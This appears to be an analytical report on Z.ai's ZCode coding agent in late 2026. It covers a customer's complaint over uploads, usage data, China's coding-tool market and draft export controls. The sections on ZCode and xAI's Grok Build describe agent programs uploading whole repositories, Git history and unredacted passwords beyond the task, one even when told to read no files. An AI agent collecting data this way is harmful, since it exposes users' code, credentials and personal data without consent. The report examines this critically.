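Chengming sent Z.ai a formal letter on 20 September and demanded a written answer by 10 October. Chengming alleged that ZCode had uploaded source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. It wanted access logs, proof of deletion and the identity of whoever had handled the data. It also asked whether its data had left China, because its contract was with Z.ai in Beijing but some of the app's network requests went to a Singapore company. It reserved the right to sue and to complain to regulators.

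Chengming counted six affected workspaces, the largest 410 MB. That is bigger than the project that ferstar's copy of ZCode had failed to upload, so this upload may have failed too. 虎嗅网 also notes that Chengming was only five months old, though this has no bearing on whether its evidence is sound. Regardless, Chengming was in an awkward position with its clients because it had to tell them whether their data had stayed inside the company.

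Other companies stopped using the app. The founder who had switched to GLM in August, described in the previous section, banned all staff from using ZCode. Another company blocked ZCode and, for a time, the cloud provider that had stored the uploads, according to a social media post that Caijing cites. The chief scientist of an AI company found no sign of a leak but planned to run more models on his own hardware.

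These reactions affect Z.ai's income differently. A company that bans ZCode can keep paying for GLM in another harness, but one that runs open weights itself pays Z.ai nothing. A few anecdotes are not enough to show which reaction was more common.

DoNews examined the uploads under Chinese law. The Personal Information Protection Law requires clear notice and informed consent, and limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. Most source code is not personal information, but Git history usually records the name and email address of everyone who changed a project, so the law could still apply. A company's code is more likely to be a trade secret, and DoNews argues that an employee who accepts an app's privacy policy cannot waive the employer's rights in that code. This is a journalist's interpretation, not a legal ruling. He Yuan, a data law specialist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University,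 concluded that coding agents should ask for permission for each file and feature.

### The share price

Z.ai's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the morning of Monday 21 September and then recovered. They closed at HK$794, up 1.79 per cent, on the day Z.ai published the source code and the two assessments. A week later they were at HK$620.5, about 22 per cent lower.

It is hard to attribute that fall to the uploads, because investors already knew about them when the shares closed higher on 21 September. OpenAI also released its GPT-6 models that week, which narrowed Z.ai's price advantage. Bans and legal claims may have contributed, but the two share prices alone are not enough to separate these causes.

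### xAI's Grok Build in July

Two months before ferstar's post, a researcher who writes as cereblab found almost the same behavior in xAI's terminal program, Grok Build. cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files, but the program still uploaded the entire repository, including its Git history, to xAI's storage on Google Cloud. When the agent read a file of passwords, it sent the contents to xAI without redacting them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes the findings.

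In another test, cereblab used a 12 GB repository that it had filled with files the model never read. The program exchanged about 192 KB with the model and uploaded 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Because of the unread files, this ratio is much larger than it would be in ordinary work, though Chinese coverage of ZCode repeated it as the excess over what a coding task needs. The test is better evidence that the uploads had nothing to do with the task than of how large the ratio usually is.

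cereblab could intercept a Grok Build upload, open it and recover a file that the agent had been told to leave alone. ZCode's encryption made such a test impossible, so outsiders had to rely on the file lists that the app left behind. In both cases, though, users had to take the company's word for what happened to their code after it arrived.

xAI switched off the uploads on 13 July, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. The company then published the program's source code under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Willison, a programmer who examined it, found parts of the upload code still there but apparently disabled. This left a clearer record than Z.ai's repository, from which the equivalent code had gone. Z.ai did more to have its remedies checked, by bringing in two outside organizations. It also had less excuse, because xAI's case had given it two months' warning to examine its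 own app.

Uploading some code is normal for a coding agent. When Cursor first indexes a project, it uploads every file to make the code searchable, and then sends only the parts that change. Cursor's checkpoints stay on the user's computer and contain only the files the agent has edited. The Hacker News reported that neither Claude Code nor Codex sent a bundle of the whole repository. ZCode could therefore have let users search their code and undo the agent's changes without collecting their Git history.

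## October to December 2026: how much ZCode is used

Public activity on GitHub gives no sign that developers abandoned ZCode after the uploads were disclosed on 18 September. By 22 November, Amplifying had attributed 2,119 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) to ZCode, and the weekly number was higher in the two months after the disclosure than in the six weeks before it. But Amplifying tracks only public code, so its count excludes the work of companies with private code, which had more to lose from an upload and therefore more reason to leave.

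### What Z.ai reported in September

Z.ai held a call with analysts on 16 September, two days before ferstar published the evidence. Management reported over two million ZCode users and $1.8 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR) for the whole company, and raised its year-end ARR target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion (李, 2026, *智谱分析师交流会*). These figures predate the scandal, so they are only a baseline for judging whether customers stayed.

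ARR projects recent orders over a full year, so at a fast-growing company it is much higher than reported revenue. Z.ai's ARR was $250 million at the end of March, about $535 million at the end of June and $1.6 billion at the end of August, according to *智谱电话会* (龙, 2026). Its first-half revenue was about $284 million when annualized, roughly half of June's ARR.

Part of the summer's growth came from customers whom Z.ai had previously turned away. 李 reports that Z.ai at one point sold only 500 Coding Plan subscriptions a day, and that sales grew more than 15-fold after it lifted the limits. Z.ai told analysts that a $5 billion financing completed on 11 September had ended the shortage of computing power for the time being. If so, a shortage would no longer be a good explanation for any further price rises.

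If Z.ai reaches $3 billion, readers will still learn little about how much ZCode is used, because revenue can also come from other sources. From October, the company expected to record a share of the revenue that cloud providers earn by hosting GLM. It had also taken orders worth over RMB1 billion for workplace uses such as cybersecurity, though 吕 (2026) cautions in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* that orders are not yet revenue.

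### Weekly pull requests before and after 18 September

Amplifying's total for ZCode rose from 1,354 on 18 October to 2,119 on 22 November. Each of these snapshots also gives the latest week's count, the change from the week before and the total for eight earlier weeks. Combining these figures gives an approximate weekly series.

| Period in 2026 | Pull requests per week |
|---|---|
| 10 August to 20 September | 86 |
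| 21 September to 4 October | 113 |
| 5 to 11 October | 173 |
| 12 to 18 October | 101 |
| 19 October to 8 November | 161 |
| 9 to 15 November | 113 |
| 16 to 22 November | 169 |

ZCode was already growing before the disclosure, so the increase straight after it is smaller than it looks. An August table from Amplifying lists 207 pull requests over what appears to be four weeks, or about 52 a week. If that rate held until 23 August, ZCode averaged about 104 a week over the next four weeks, close to the weekly average of 113 in the fortnight after that. From 5 October to 22 November, the average was about 148 a week.

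Z.ai's free-token offer may explain the peak in early October. The offer ended on 7 October, and the number of pull requests fell by 41.6 per cent the following week. But the numbers are so small that a few people could cause such swings. The latest week's 49.6 per cent rise, for example, amounts to 56 pull requests.

### ZCode beside its rivals

The next table compares ZCode with six rivals, including Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin, which both work mainly in the cloud. The figures for rivals come from Amplifying's *Agent Trends* and two editions of its *Coding Agents Index*.

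| Agent | Week to 23 August | Week to 25 October | A week in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 514,000 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Codex | 172,000 | 334,000 | 293,000 |
| Cursor | 89,205 | 128,000 | 115,000 |
| Jules | 22,843 | 27,021 | 17,194 |
| GitHub Copilot | 13,954 | 12,966 | 10,021 |
| Devin | 7,845 | 8,709 | 12,036 |
| ZCode | about 52 | about 161 | 113 to 169 |

ZCode's and Claude Code's counts both roughly tripled between August and November, and Claude Code's remained more than 10,000 times as large. ZCode's growth may therefore be due more to the general spread of coding agents than to anything Z.ai did.

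The late-November figures for Copilot and Jules are plainly faulty. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports 170 pull requests from Copilot and 9 from Jules in one week. It describes Copilot's decline as real, yet calls Jules "the quiet riser". A failure in data collection is much more likely than almost all users of both products stopping within weeks. The late-November figures for the other three large agents are close to those in the table: 1.9 million for Claude Code, 286,000 for Codex and 107,000 for Cursor.

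Amplifying ranks ZCode tenth of 47 agents, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the rank seems to depend on recent pull requests, which Amplifying can count for only a few agents. In its November ranking table, ZCode has 584 pull requests over about four weeks, while sixth-placed Devin has 39,700. Amplifying's separate list of total output covers 30 agents and omits ZCode. ZCode's total of 2,119 would place it 28th, although that list mixes pull requests with individual saved changes.

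### What the tracker can and cannot see

Amplifying searches GitHub for marks that identify coding agents. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, Copilot's cloud agent, Devin and Jules work through their own accounts, so Amplifying can count that work exactly. Claude Code and Cursor add a credit to the work they produce. For Codex, Amplifying counts jobs run in OpenAI's cloud but misses most work done in the terminal.

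Amplifying identifies ZCode's work by a credit in the pull request, which the tool or the author has to add. It does not check which program wrote the code, so someone could credit ZCode for work it did not do, or use it every day and never mention it. Amplifying also cannot see private repositories, and some ways of merging a pull request erase the credit.

Most of the error is probably undercounting. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes et al., 2026) searched 128,018 established projects for traces of 63 agents. In samples checked by hand, only 0.25 to 2 per cent of the traces were false matches, depending on the type of trace, but such checks can't show how much agent work left no trace.

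A product can also seem to change in popularity when it only changes how it signs its work. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, then about a million changes a month that spring. It already had a large business, so most of the increase came from the new signatures. ZCode might be far more visible if it signed everything by default.

### What a merge means

Project owners accepted 83.9 per cent (920 of 1,096) of the pull requests that ZCode users opened between 21 September and 15 November. In Amplifying's November index, the rate was 91.2 per cent for Claude Code, 85.5 per cent for Codex, 74.2 per cent for Cursor and 68.1 per cent for Copilot.

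These rates are weak evidence of the code's quality, since the person who accepts a change is often the person who submitted it. Only 6.3 per cent of ZCode's merged pull requests had any recorded review, even from an automated reviewer. In an earlier sample of 120, half were merged within 20 minutes. The faulty fix in the first section, which removed the discount from the invoice, could have been merged just as quickly if no test had covered invoices.

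ZCode's merge rate was 91.7 per cent in the eight weeks to 4 October, when only 2.5 per cent of merged changes had a review. The later fall could mean that the code got worse, or that more of it went to projects where someone else decides whether to merge it. The increase in reviews fits the second explanation.

Amplifying also estimates the share of work reviewed by a person other than its author, counting only repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). The share was 31.6 per cent for ZCode, similar to Claude Code's 30.5 and far below Copilot's 80.5. But ZCode's share was 13.3 per cent in a sample taken two weeks earlier, even though the two sampling periods overlapped by half. The sample is too small to rank ZCode against Claude Code.

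Of the sampled changes, 60.8 per cent included tests, compared with 47.5 per cent of Claude Code's. But a change that includes a test file is not necessarily well tested.

### 115 people and two million users

As of November, Amplifying's most recent sample contained 432 ZCode pull requests, opened by 115 people. That is one person for every 17,000 of ZCode's reported users. At the same average of 3.8 pull requests per person, about 560 people would account for all of ZCode's pull requests since June, or fewer if some people kept coming back to open more.

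Both figures can be correct because they count different things. At November's pace, 432 pull requests would take about three weeks. If 200,000 of the two million users were active in those weeks, one in 50 of them opened a public pull request, and one in 35 of those people credited ZCode, Amplifying would find 114 people. It would find the same number if only 20,000 users were active and people credited ZCode ten times as often. The count of 115 is therefore not enough to tell whether ZCode has many active users or few.

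Neither figure measures market share. The two million are probably registered accounts, and the pull requests come from a small, self-selected group of people who work in public. Calculating market share would require the number of people who used each agent in the same period, or the amount they spent.

The number of visible authors barely changed, from 117 in October's sample to 115 in November's. Amplifying does not report how many people were in both samples, so we can't tell whether most of them stayed or newcomers replaced those who left.

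Amplifying also compares the average number of pull requests per author, which is 1.4 for Claude Code, 2.2 for Codex and 9.7 for Devin. It interprets a high average as a sign that a small group uses the agent heavily. ZCode's average of 3.8 does not support that conclusion, because the sample covers a large part of ZCode's recent output, so regular users appear several times. A sample of Claude Code's work covers a tiny part of nearly two million pull requests a week, so even a heavy user would seldom appear twice.

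### Where the authors live

China's share of ZCode's authors rose from 44 per cent in the October snapshot to 64 per cent in the November one. Germany's share fell from 17 to 6 per cent. Russia, also at 17 per cent in October, was not on November's list of leading countries. Britain, which was not on the October list, was second in November with 9 per cent.

The location data are too sparse to conclude that foreigners left after the scandal. They come from authors' GitHub profiles, where many people leave their location blank. November's percentages could come from as few as 33 people, 21 of them in China. With a group that small, chance alone could move China's share by 15 percentage points in either direction. The mix of programming languages was just as unstable. Scala was not among the leading languages in October but accounted for 12 per cent of the classified work in November, which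 one busy project could explain.

China came first both times, by a wide margin. Its share was also well above the 16.3 per cent Amplifying found for Codex and the 9.4 per cent it found for Cursor. ZCode's visible users are therefore probably more concentrated in China than those of its American rivals, but the data are too sparse to show by how much, and they exclude private work.

### Version 4 and GLM-5.4

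Z.ai kept updating ZCode, from version 3.14.0, which removed the uploads in September, to version 4.1.2 on 1 December. It released a new flagship model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Amplifying's count ended the day before, so it cannot show whether the model attracted new users or brought back former ones.

GLM-5.4 can read images and has a context window of one million tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). ZCode's agent can therefore inspect a web page it has built without switching to GLM-5.3-Flash.

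The model also has a new design, which Z.ai calls a Loop Transformer. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model repeats some of the layers, refining the result on each pass. If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, it does as much computation as a 100-layer model but stores only 60 layers, which saves memory.

Z.ai presents GLM-5.4 as equal in performance to models with two to three trillion parameters, according to *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026). GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion, almost the same as GLM-5.2. But Z.ai's published figures came only from a test model with 30 billion parameters, as 송 (2026) points out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*. They are weak evidence for the full model, because a technique that helps a small model may help less in one 25 times larger.

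At first, only Coding Plan subscribers could use GLM-5.4. SiliconANGLE reported that Z.ai had also given subscribers first access to GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai plans to publish GLM-5.4's weights after further safety work, so outside providers cannot yet host the model and sell access to it.

Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, describes subscribing to the plan just to test the model. The subscription key also worked with Z.ai's general API, so he did not need ZCode to use what he had paid for. He wrote a plugin for a different command-line program and ran GLM-5.4 there. When he asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it drew a recognizable bird on a bicycle that did not look steerable, about as good as GLM-5.3's attempt.

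## Chinese companies' own coding tools, 2025 to December 2026

ZCode arrived late among Chinese coding tools. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its AI code editor Trae in January 2025, almost a year before the first version of ZCode and 17 months before Z.ai promoted ZCode worldwide. Alibaba and Tencent also had coding tools by the summer of 2025. Z.ai itself had offered an earlier tool, CodeGeeX, since 2022, as an assistant that works inside other companies' editors.

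| Tool | Launch | Price | Main models | Source code | Disclosed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae (ByteDance) | January 2025 | Free, then $10 a month from May 2025; new billing method in February 2026 | Doubao and others | Editor closed | 1.6 million monthly users at the end of 2025 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Free program, model use extra | Qwen | Open | – |
| CodeBuddy (Tencent) | July 2025 (editor) | Business price raised in May 2026 | Hunyuan, DeepSeek and others | Closed | 6.9% of China's paid market in 2025 |
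| Qoder (Alibaba) | August 2025 | $20 a month in 2025; long-running free offer ended in May 2026 | Qwen and others | Closed | 47.6% of China's paid market in 2025 |
| ZCode (Z.ai) | Late 2025 | Free app; GLM Coding Plan from $18 a month | GLM | Published in September 2026, alongside a closed version | 2 million users in September 2026 |
| Kimi Code (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Part of Kimi subscriptions, repriced in July 2026 | Kimi | Open | – |

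DeepSeek and MiniMax compete mainly through their models. DeepSeek also has a harness, one of those Liu and Han tested. MiniMax sells a coding subscription for use in other companies' tools.

### Who moved first

Chinese companies reach developers by publishing open weights that run in other companies' tools, selling cheap subscriptions and giving away their own apps. Z.ai does all three, but it probably pioneered only the cheap subscription.

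DeepSeek's R1 model made open weights widely known in January 2025. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 with open weights and let developers run it in Claude Code, which made open-weight models convenient to use with coding agents. Z.ai took the same approach with GLM-4.5 later that month.

The GLM Coding Plan seems to have been the first flat-fee coding plan from these companies. Moonshot, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of ByteDance and Alibaba later sold similar ones.

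ByteDance released a free coding app before Z.ai did, and its offer was more generous. In early 2025, users of its editor, Trae, could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o at no charge, so ByteDance was paying American competitors to attract users. Z.ai's free trial runs on its own model, GLM, so Z.ai pays only for the computing.

By the time Z.ai promoted ZCode, its competitors were charging more and offering less for free. 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月*, an opinionated article on a Chinese technology site, lists the changes. Trae switched to a new billing method in February 2026, the same month Z.ai raised its API prices. In May, Alibaba ended Qoder's long-running free offer and Tencent raised its prices for businesses. ByteDance added a paid professional plan to its Doubao assistant in June. In July, as ZCode's free trial began, Tencent launched a premium plan for individuals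 and Moonshot cut Kimi's free allowance.

### The Chinese market

In July 2026, the research firm IDC published 2025 market shares for AI coding tools in China. Alibaba had 47.6 per cent, more than the next four companies combined, according to 雷峰网's *权威报告：阿里AI编程市场份额第一，超第二至第五名总和* (2026). Z.ai's CodeGeeX came second with 11.5 per cent, followed by SenseTime's Raccoon with 10.5, Tencent's CodeBuddy with 6.9 and Baidu's Comate with 6.0.

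These shares are of a very small market, which IDC valued at 399 million yuan, or about $59 million. IDC counted only subscription fees paid specifically for a coding tool. It left out tools bundled with cloud servers, companies' use of their own tools, and API calls. SpaceX's Cursor business earned $59 million about every five days in August and September 2026. Z.ai's open platform and API business took in more than twice that amount in the first half of 2026. The years differ, and everyone's sales were growing quickly, but IDC's table clearly leaves out most of what Chinese companies earn from developers.

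Trae is not in IDC's top five, but it may still have had many users, because the ranking is based on fees, which free users don't pay. It is also unclear whether IDC counted the GLM Coding Plan, since it lists only CodeGeeX under Z.ai.

The tools rank differently by number of visits. Tencent's WorkBuddy, a desktop agent for office work that also writes code, had 20.97 million visits in June 2026, according to the research firm Analysys. That was more than the Chinese edition of Trae and Alibaba's QoderWork combined. WorkBuddy had 13.09 million more visits than QoderWork, so QoderWork had about 7.9 million and Trae's Chinese edition had fewer than 13.1 million. A person who opens a tool every working day makes over 20 visits a month, so each tool could have far fewer users than visits.

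Alibaba's main strength is its existing business customers. Its workplace app DingTalk serves more than 26 million organizations, and Alibaba can sell them a coding tool together with cloud servers. 钛媒体's *人均代码产出提升 14.6%，亚信科技万人 AI Coding 跃迁之路*, a promotional case study, reports that nearly 10,000 developers at AsiaInfo, a software supplier to telecoms companies, used Qoder and produced 14.6 per cent more code per person. That figure does not measure code quality, and a promotional case study is unlikely to report a failure. But winning a customer of that size brings in thousands of users at once, and Z.ai has no comparable workplace app to help it do so.

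The large companies are also building coding into broader products. On 27 July, Alibaba began testing a new office product that combines QoderWork with two other agents. Tencent and ByteDance reorganized their agent teams the same month. On 22 September, Alibaba relaunched Qoder as a coding platform "for everyone", according to 钛媒体's *一间项目室里长出的Qoder* (2026). If companies come to expect one agent for code, documents and meetings, they will be less likely to adopt a separate coding app, even a free one.

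### American restrictions

Limits on access to American models have hurt some Chinese tools and helped others. Trae, which owed much of its early appeal abroad to Claude, lost access to it in November 2025, two months after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies. ZCode is built around Z.ai's own model and did not depend on an American supplier, although users who connect a Claude key are still subject to Anthropic's terms.

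Inside China, the same restrictions favor domestic tools, and the government's warning about Claude Code in July 2026 strengthened the effect. Under the warning, published by a vulnerability database, organizations were to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to repaired ones, so it was not a ban. But Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that more Chinese companies would probably abandon foreign AI tools (Chang 2026, *Beyond Claude Code*). Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group soon sent its staff a notice similar to Alibaba's ban on Claude Code.

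Outside China, restrictions help Chinese companies only when they affect ordinary customers, as the three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5 did in June. A developer in Paris who can buy Claude, Codex and Copilot does not need a Chinese substitute and will judge ZCode on its price and quality.

### Too few chips

Low prices attract more work than some of these companies can process. In July 2026, Moonshot paused new consumer subscriptions and Z.ai was still rationing its Coding Plan. American export controls on advanced chips are one cause of the shortage of computing capacity, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

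The shortage probably affects Moonshot and Z.ai more than Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which run large cloud businesses and can move capacity to the products they prioritize. Z.ai buys much of its computing from others. But Alibaba's capacity is also under pressure. Its cloud revenue from charging for model use by the token grew 15-fold in the first five months of 2026.

This weakens the case for giving away an app, because a company that cannot meet current demand gains little from adding to it. When Moonshot and Z.ai turned away paying customers in July, those customers could go to an outside provider hosting the same open weights or to an American company.

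### Bans, data and the law

A foreign company considering a Chinese coding agent has to decide whether it can send its code to a company subject to Chinese law. Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the matter, argued in 2025 that Beijing can compel companies to share data. Corporate lawyers raise the same concern.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and several subsidiaries on its Entity List, so American companies need a license to export controlled technology to them. The listing does not bar American developers from buying a Coding Plan, but an agent sends code to the model's servers as it works, so a company with private code may need legal advice on whether that counts as an export.

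Governments have so far mostly targeted DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025. Australia banned it from government devices the following month, and the Czech Republic barred it from public administration in July. None of these decisions was about coding agents. A government that objects to its employees sending questions to a chatbot would have stronger reasons to object to an agent that can read files and run commands, as the discovery of ZCode's uploads showed in September 2026.

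Most of these concerns apply much less to a company's published weights than to its service or app. A bank in Frankfurt can download GLM-5.2, run it on its own computers inside an open-source harness and send nothing to China. It would still have to consider whether the model writes insecure or biased code, but it could test for that. If the bank used ZCode with the Coding Plan, it would have to send Z.ai its prompts and parts of its code. Legal worries therefore push foreign customers to use Chinese models without Chinese tools.

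### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also limit what Chinese companies offer abroad. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Companies could not export banned technologies and would need a license to export restricted ones.

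The draft is milder than an earlier idea. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October proposal regulates the transfer of technology and does not restrict access. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between using a model through an online service and putting it on servers abroad.

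The next table shows how the draft would apply to the ways a foreign customer might use Z.ai's technology. It is based on the answers the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave reporters on the same day.

| How the customer gets it | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | Not covered |
| As a light version running on the customer's own device | Not covered |
| As weights or code that are already public | Not covered |
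| As a new open-source release | Near-automatic license |
| From a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| As a restricted model installed on the customer's servers abroad | License needed |

ZCode with the Coding Plan belongs in the first row, so Z.ai could keep selling it worldwide. Z.ai had published the code of one version of the app on 21 September, less than four weeks before the proposal, which probably puts that code outside the controls too.

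Z.ai's models are more likely to be affected. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

GLM-5.2 is far below the first two limits. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for every token of text, so a model with that many active parameters would need about 417 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ calculations. GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5, which Z.ai trained on 28.5 trillion tokens.

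Only the third condition could apply. 荣 counts DeepSeek V4 Pro among the global top ten, and GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than that model on the Intelligence Index in June. It is unclear which ranking officials would use, and a model's place can change within weeks. GLM-5.2 would be exempt because its weights are public. GLM-5.4's were not yet public in November, so if it ranks high enough, Z.ai would need a license to install it on a foreign customer's servers. Z.ai could also need one to let a foreign cloud company host the model before publishing the weights. This could affect its revenue, because it expects to earn money from cloud providers that host GLM. Z.ai could mostly avoid the problem by publishing the weights first, but then anyone could host the model.

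Agents have limits of their own. The draft would restrict an agent that meets any one of three sets of conditions:

1. it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 per cent success on the subtasks;
2. it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, provided they also meet limits on speed and consistency;
3. it can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time, and succeed as often when it combines three or more.

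Existing products come close to these limits. In January 2026, Moonshot advertised that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents. ZCode's workflows also run several agents, and its Goals divide a job into smaller ones, but Z.ai has not published the figures needed to compare it with the limits. "Accuracy" in dividing a job is hard to measure because a bug can often be fixed in several good ways, so two testers could disagree on whether an agent is restricted.

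The cybersecurity rules would affect Z.ai as well. The draft would ban exports of technology that automatically generates malicious code and restrict technology that helps find security flaws, which GLM-5.3 does unusually well. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that anyone could already download that model. How the rules apply to later models with similar abilities may depend on whether officials see them mainly as tools for defense or attack.

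The controls were not final in early December. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries can still change the limits. But one part took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign ownership. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the requirement also covers deals that were already under way.

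The rule on ownership follows the case of Manus, an agent company that developed its product in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it would remain independent. Other Chinese companies that want to sell themselves to an American buyer, as Cursor did to SpaceX, can now expect the government to examine the deal.

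DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, less than a week after the announcement, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. 玉渊谭天 is affiliated with China's state broadcaster and was trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry to the world, so it had reason to choose reassuring examples. DIGITIMES predicts in *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) that the restrictions on companies expanding overseas will become more clearly defined. Beijing could still revise the list again to include access through apps, which is a risk for foreign customers.

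### Global tools or global models?

Some data suggest that Chinese companies are becoming worldwide suppliers of developer tools. ByteDance reported that Trae had over 6 million registered users in nearly 200 countries at the end of 2025, with 1.6 million active each month. ZCode reportedly had two million users by September 2026. In November, about a third of its visible authors on GitHub who gave a location were outside China.

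But neither company has disclosed how many of its users are abroad. Trae could have users in 200 countries and still have most of them in China. ZCode's foreign share comes from only a few dozen people. Foreign developers also have many other tools available. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that makes one of them, covers 36 coding agents and workspaces.

There is stronger evidence that Chinese models are used abroad. *State of AI*, the analysis of OpenRouter data, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in one week in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, averaging around 13 per cent over a year. American companies have also built on Chinese models. Cursor's Composer is derived from Moonshot's models, and developers at large American companies have been using it, many perhaps without knowing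 its origin. Shen reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

OpenRouter's users are not typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to change models. Large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so OpenRouter's data doesn't include those tokens.

Heavy use of the models also brings in relatively little money. At the average prices given earlier for OpenRouter in mid-2025, open models, including non-Chinese ones, handled about a fifth of the tokens but received about 3 per cent of the spending. Part of that went to outside providers that host the models rather than to the companies that trained them. A popular app with its own subscription would let a Chinese company keep more of the revenue, which helps explain why Z.ai and Moonshot built tools even though their models were already spreading without them.

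Trae is the best evidence that foreign developers will install a Chinese coding tool, but it attracted its first users abroad by offering Claude and GPT. Composer and the OpenRouter data show foreign developers using Chinese models, mostly through American products. ZCode combines a Chinese model with a Chinese tool, and so far there is little evidence that many developers outside China use the two together.
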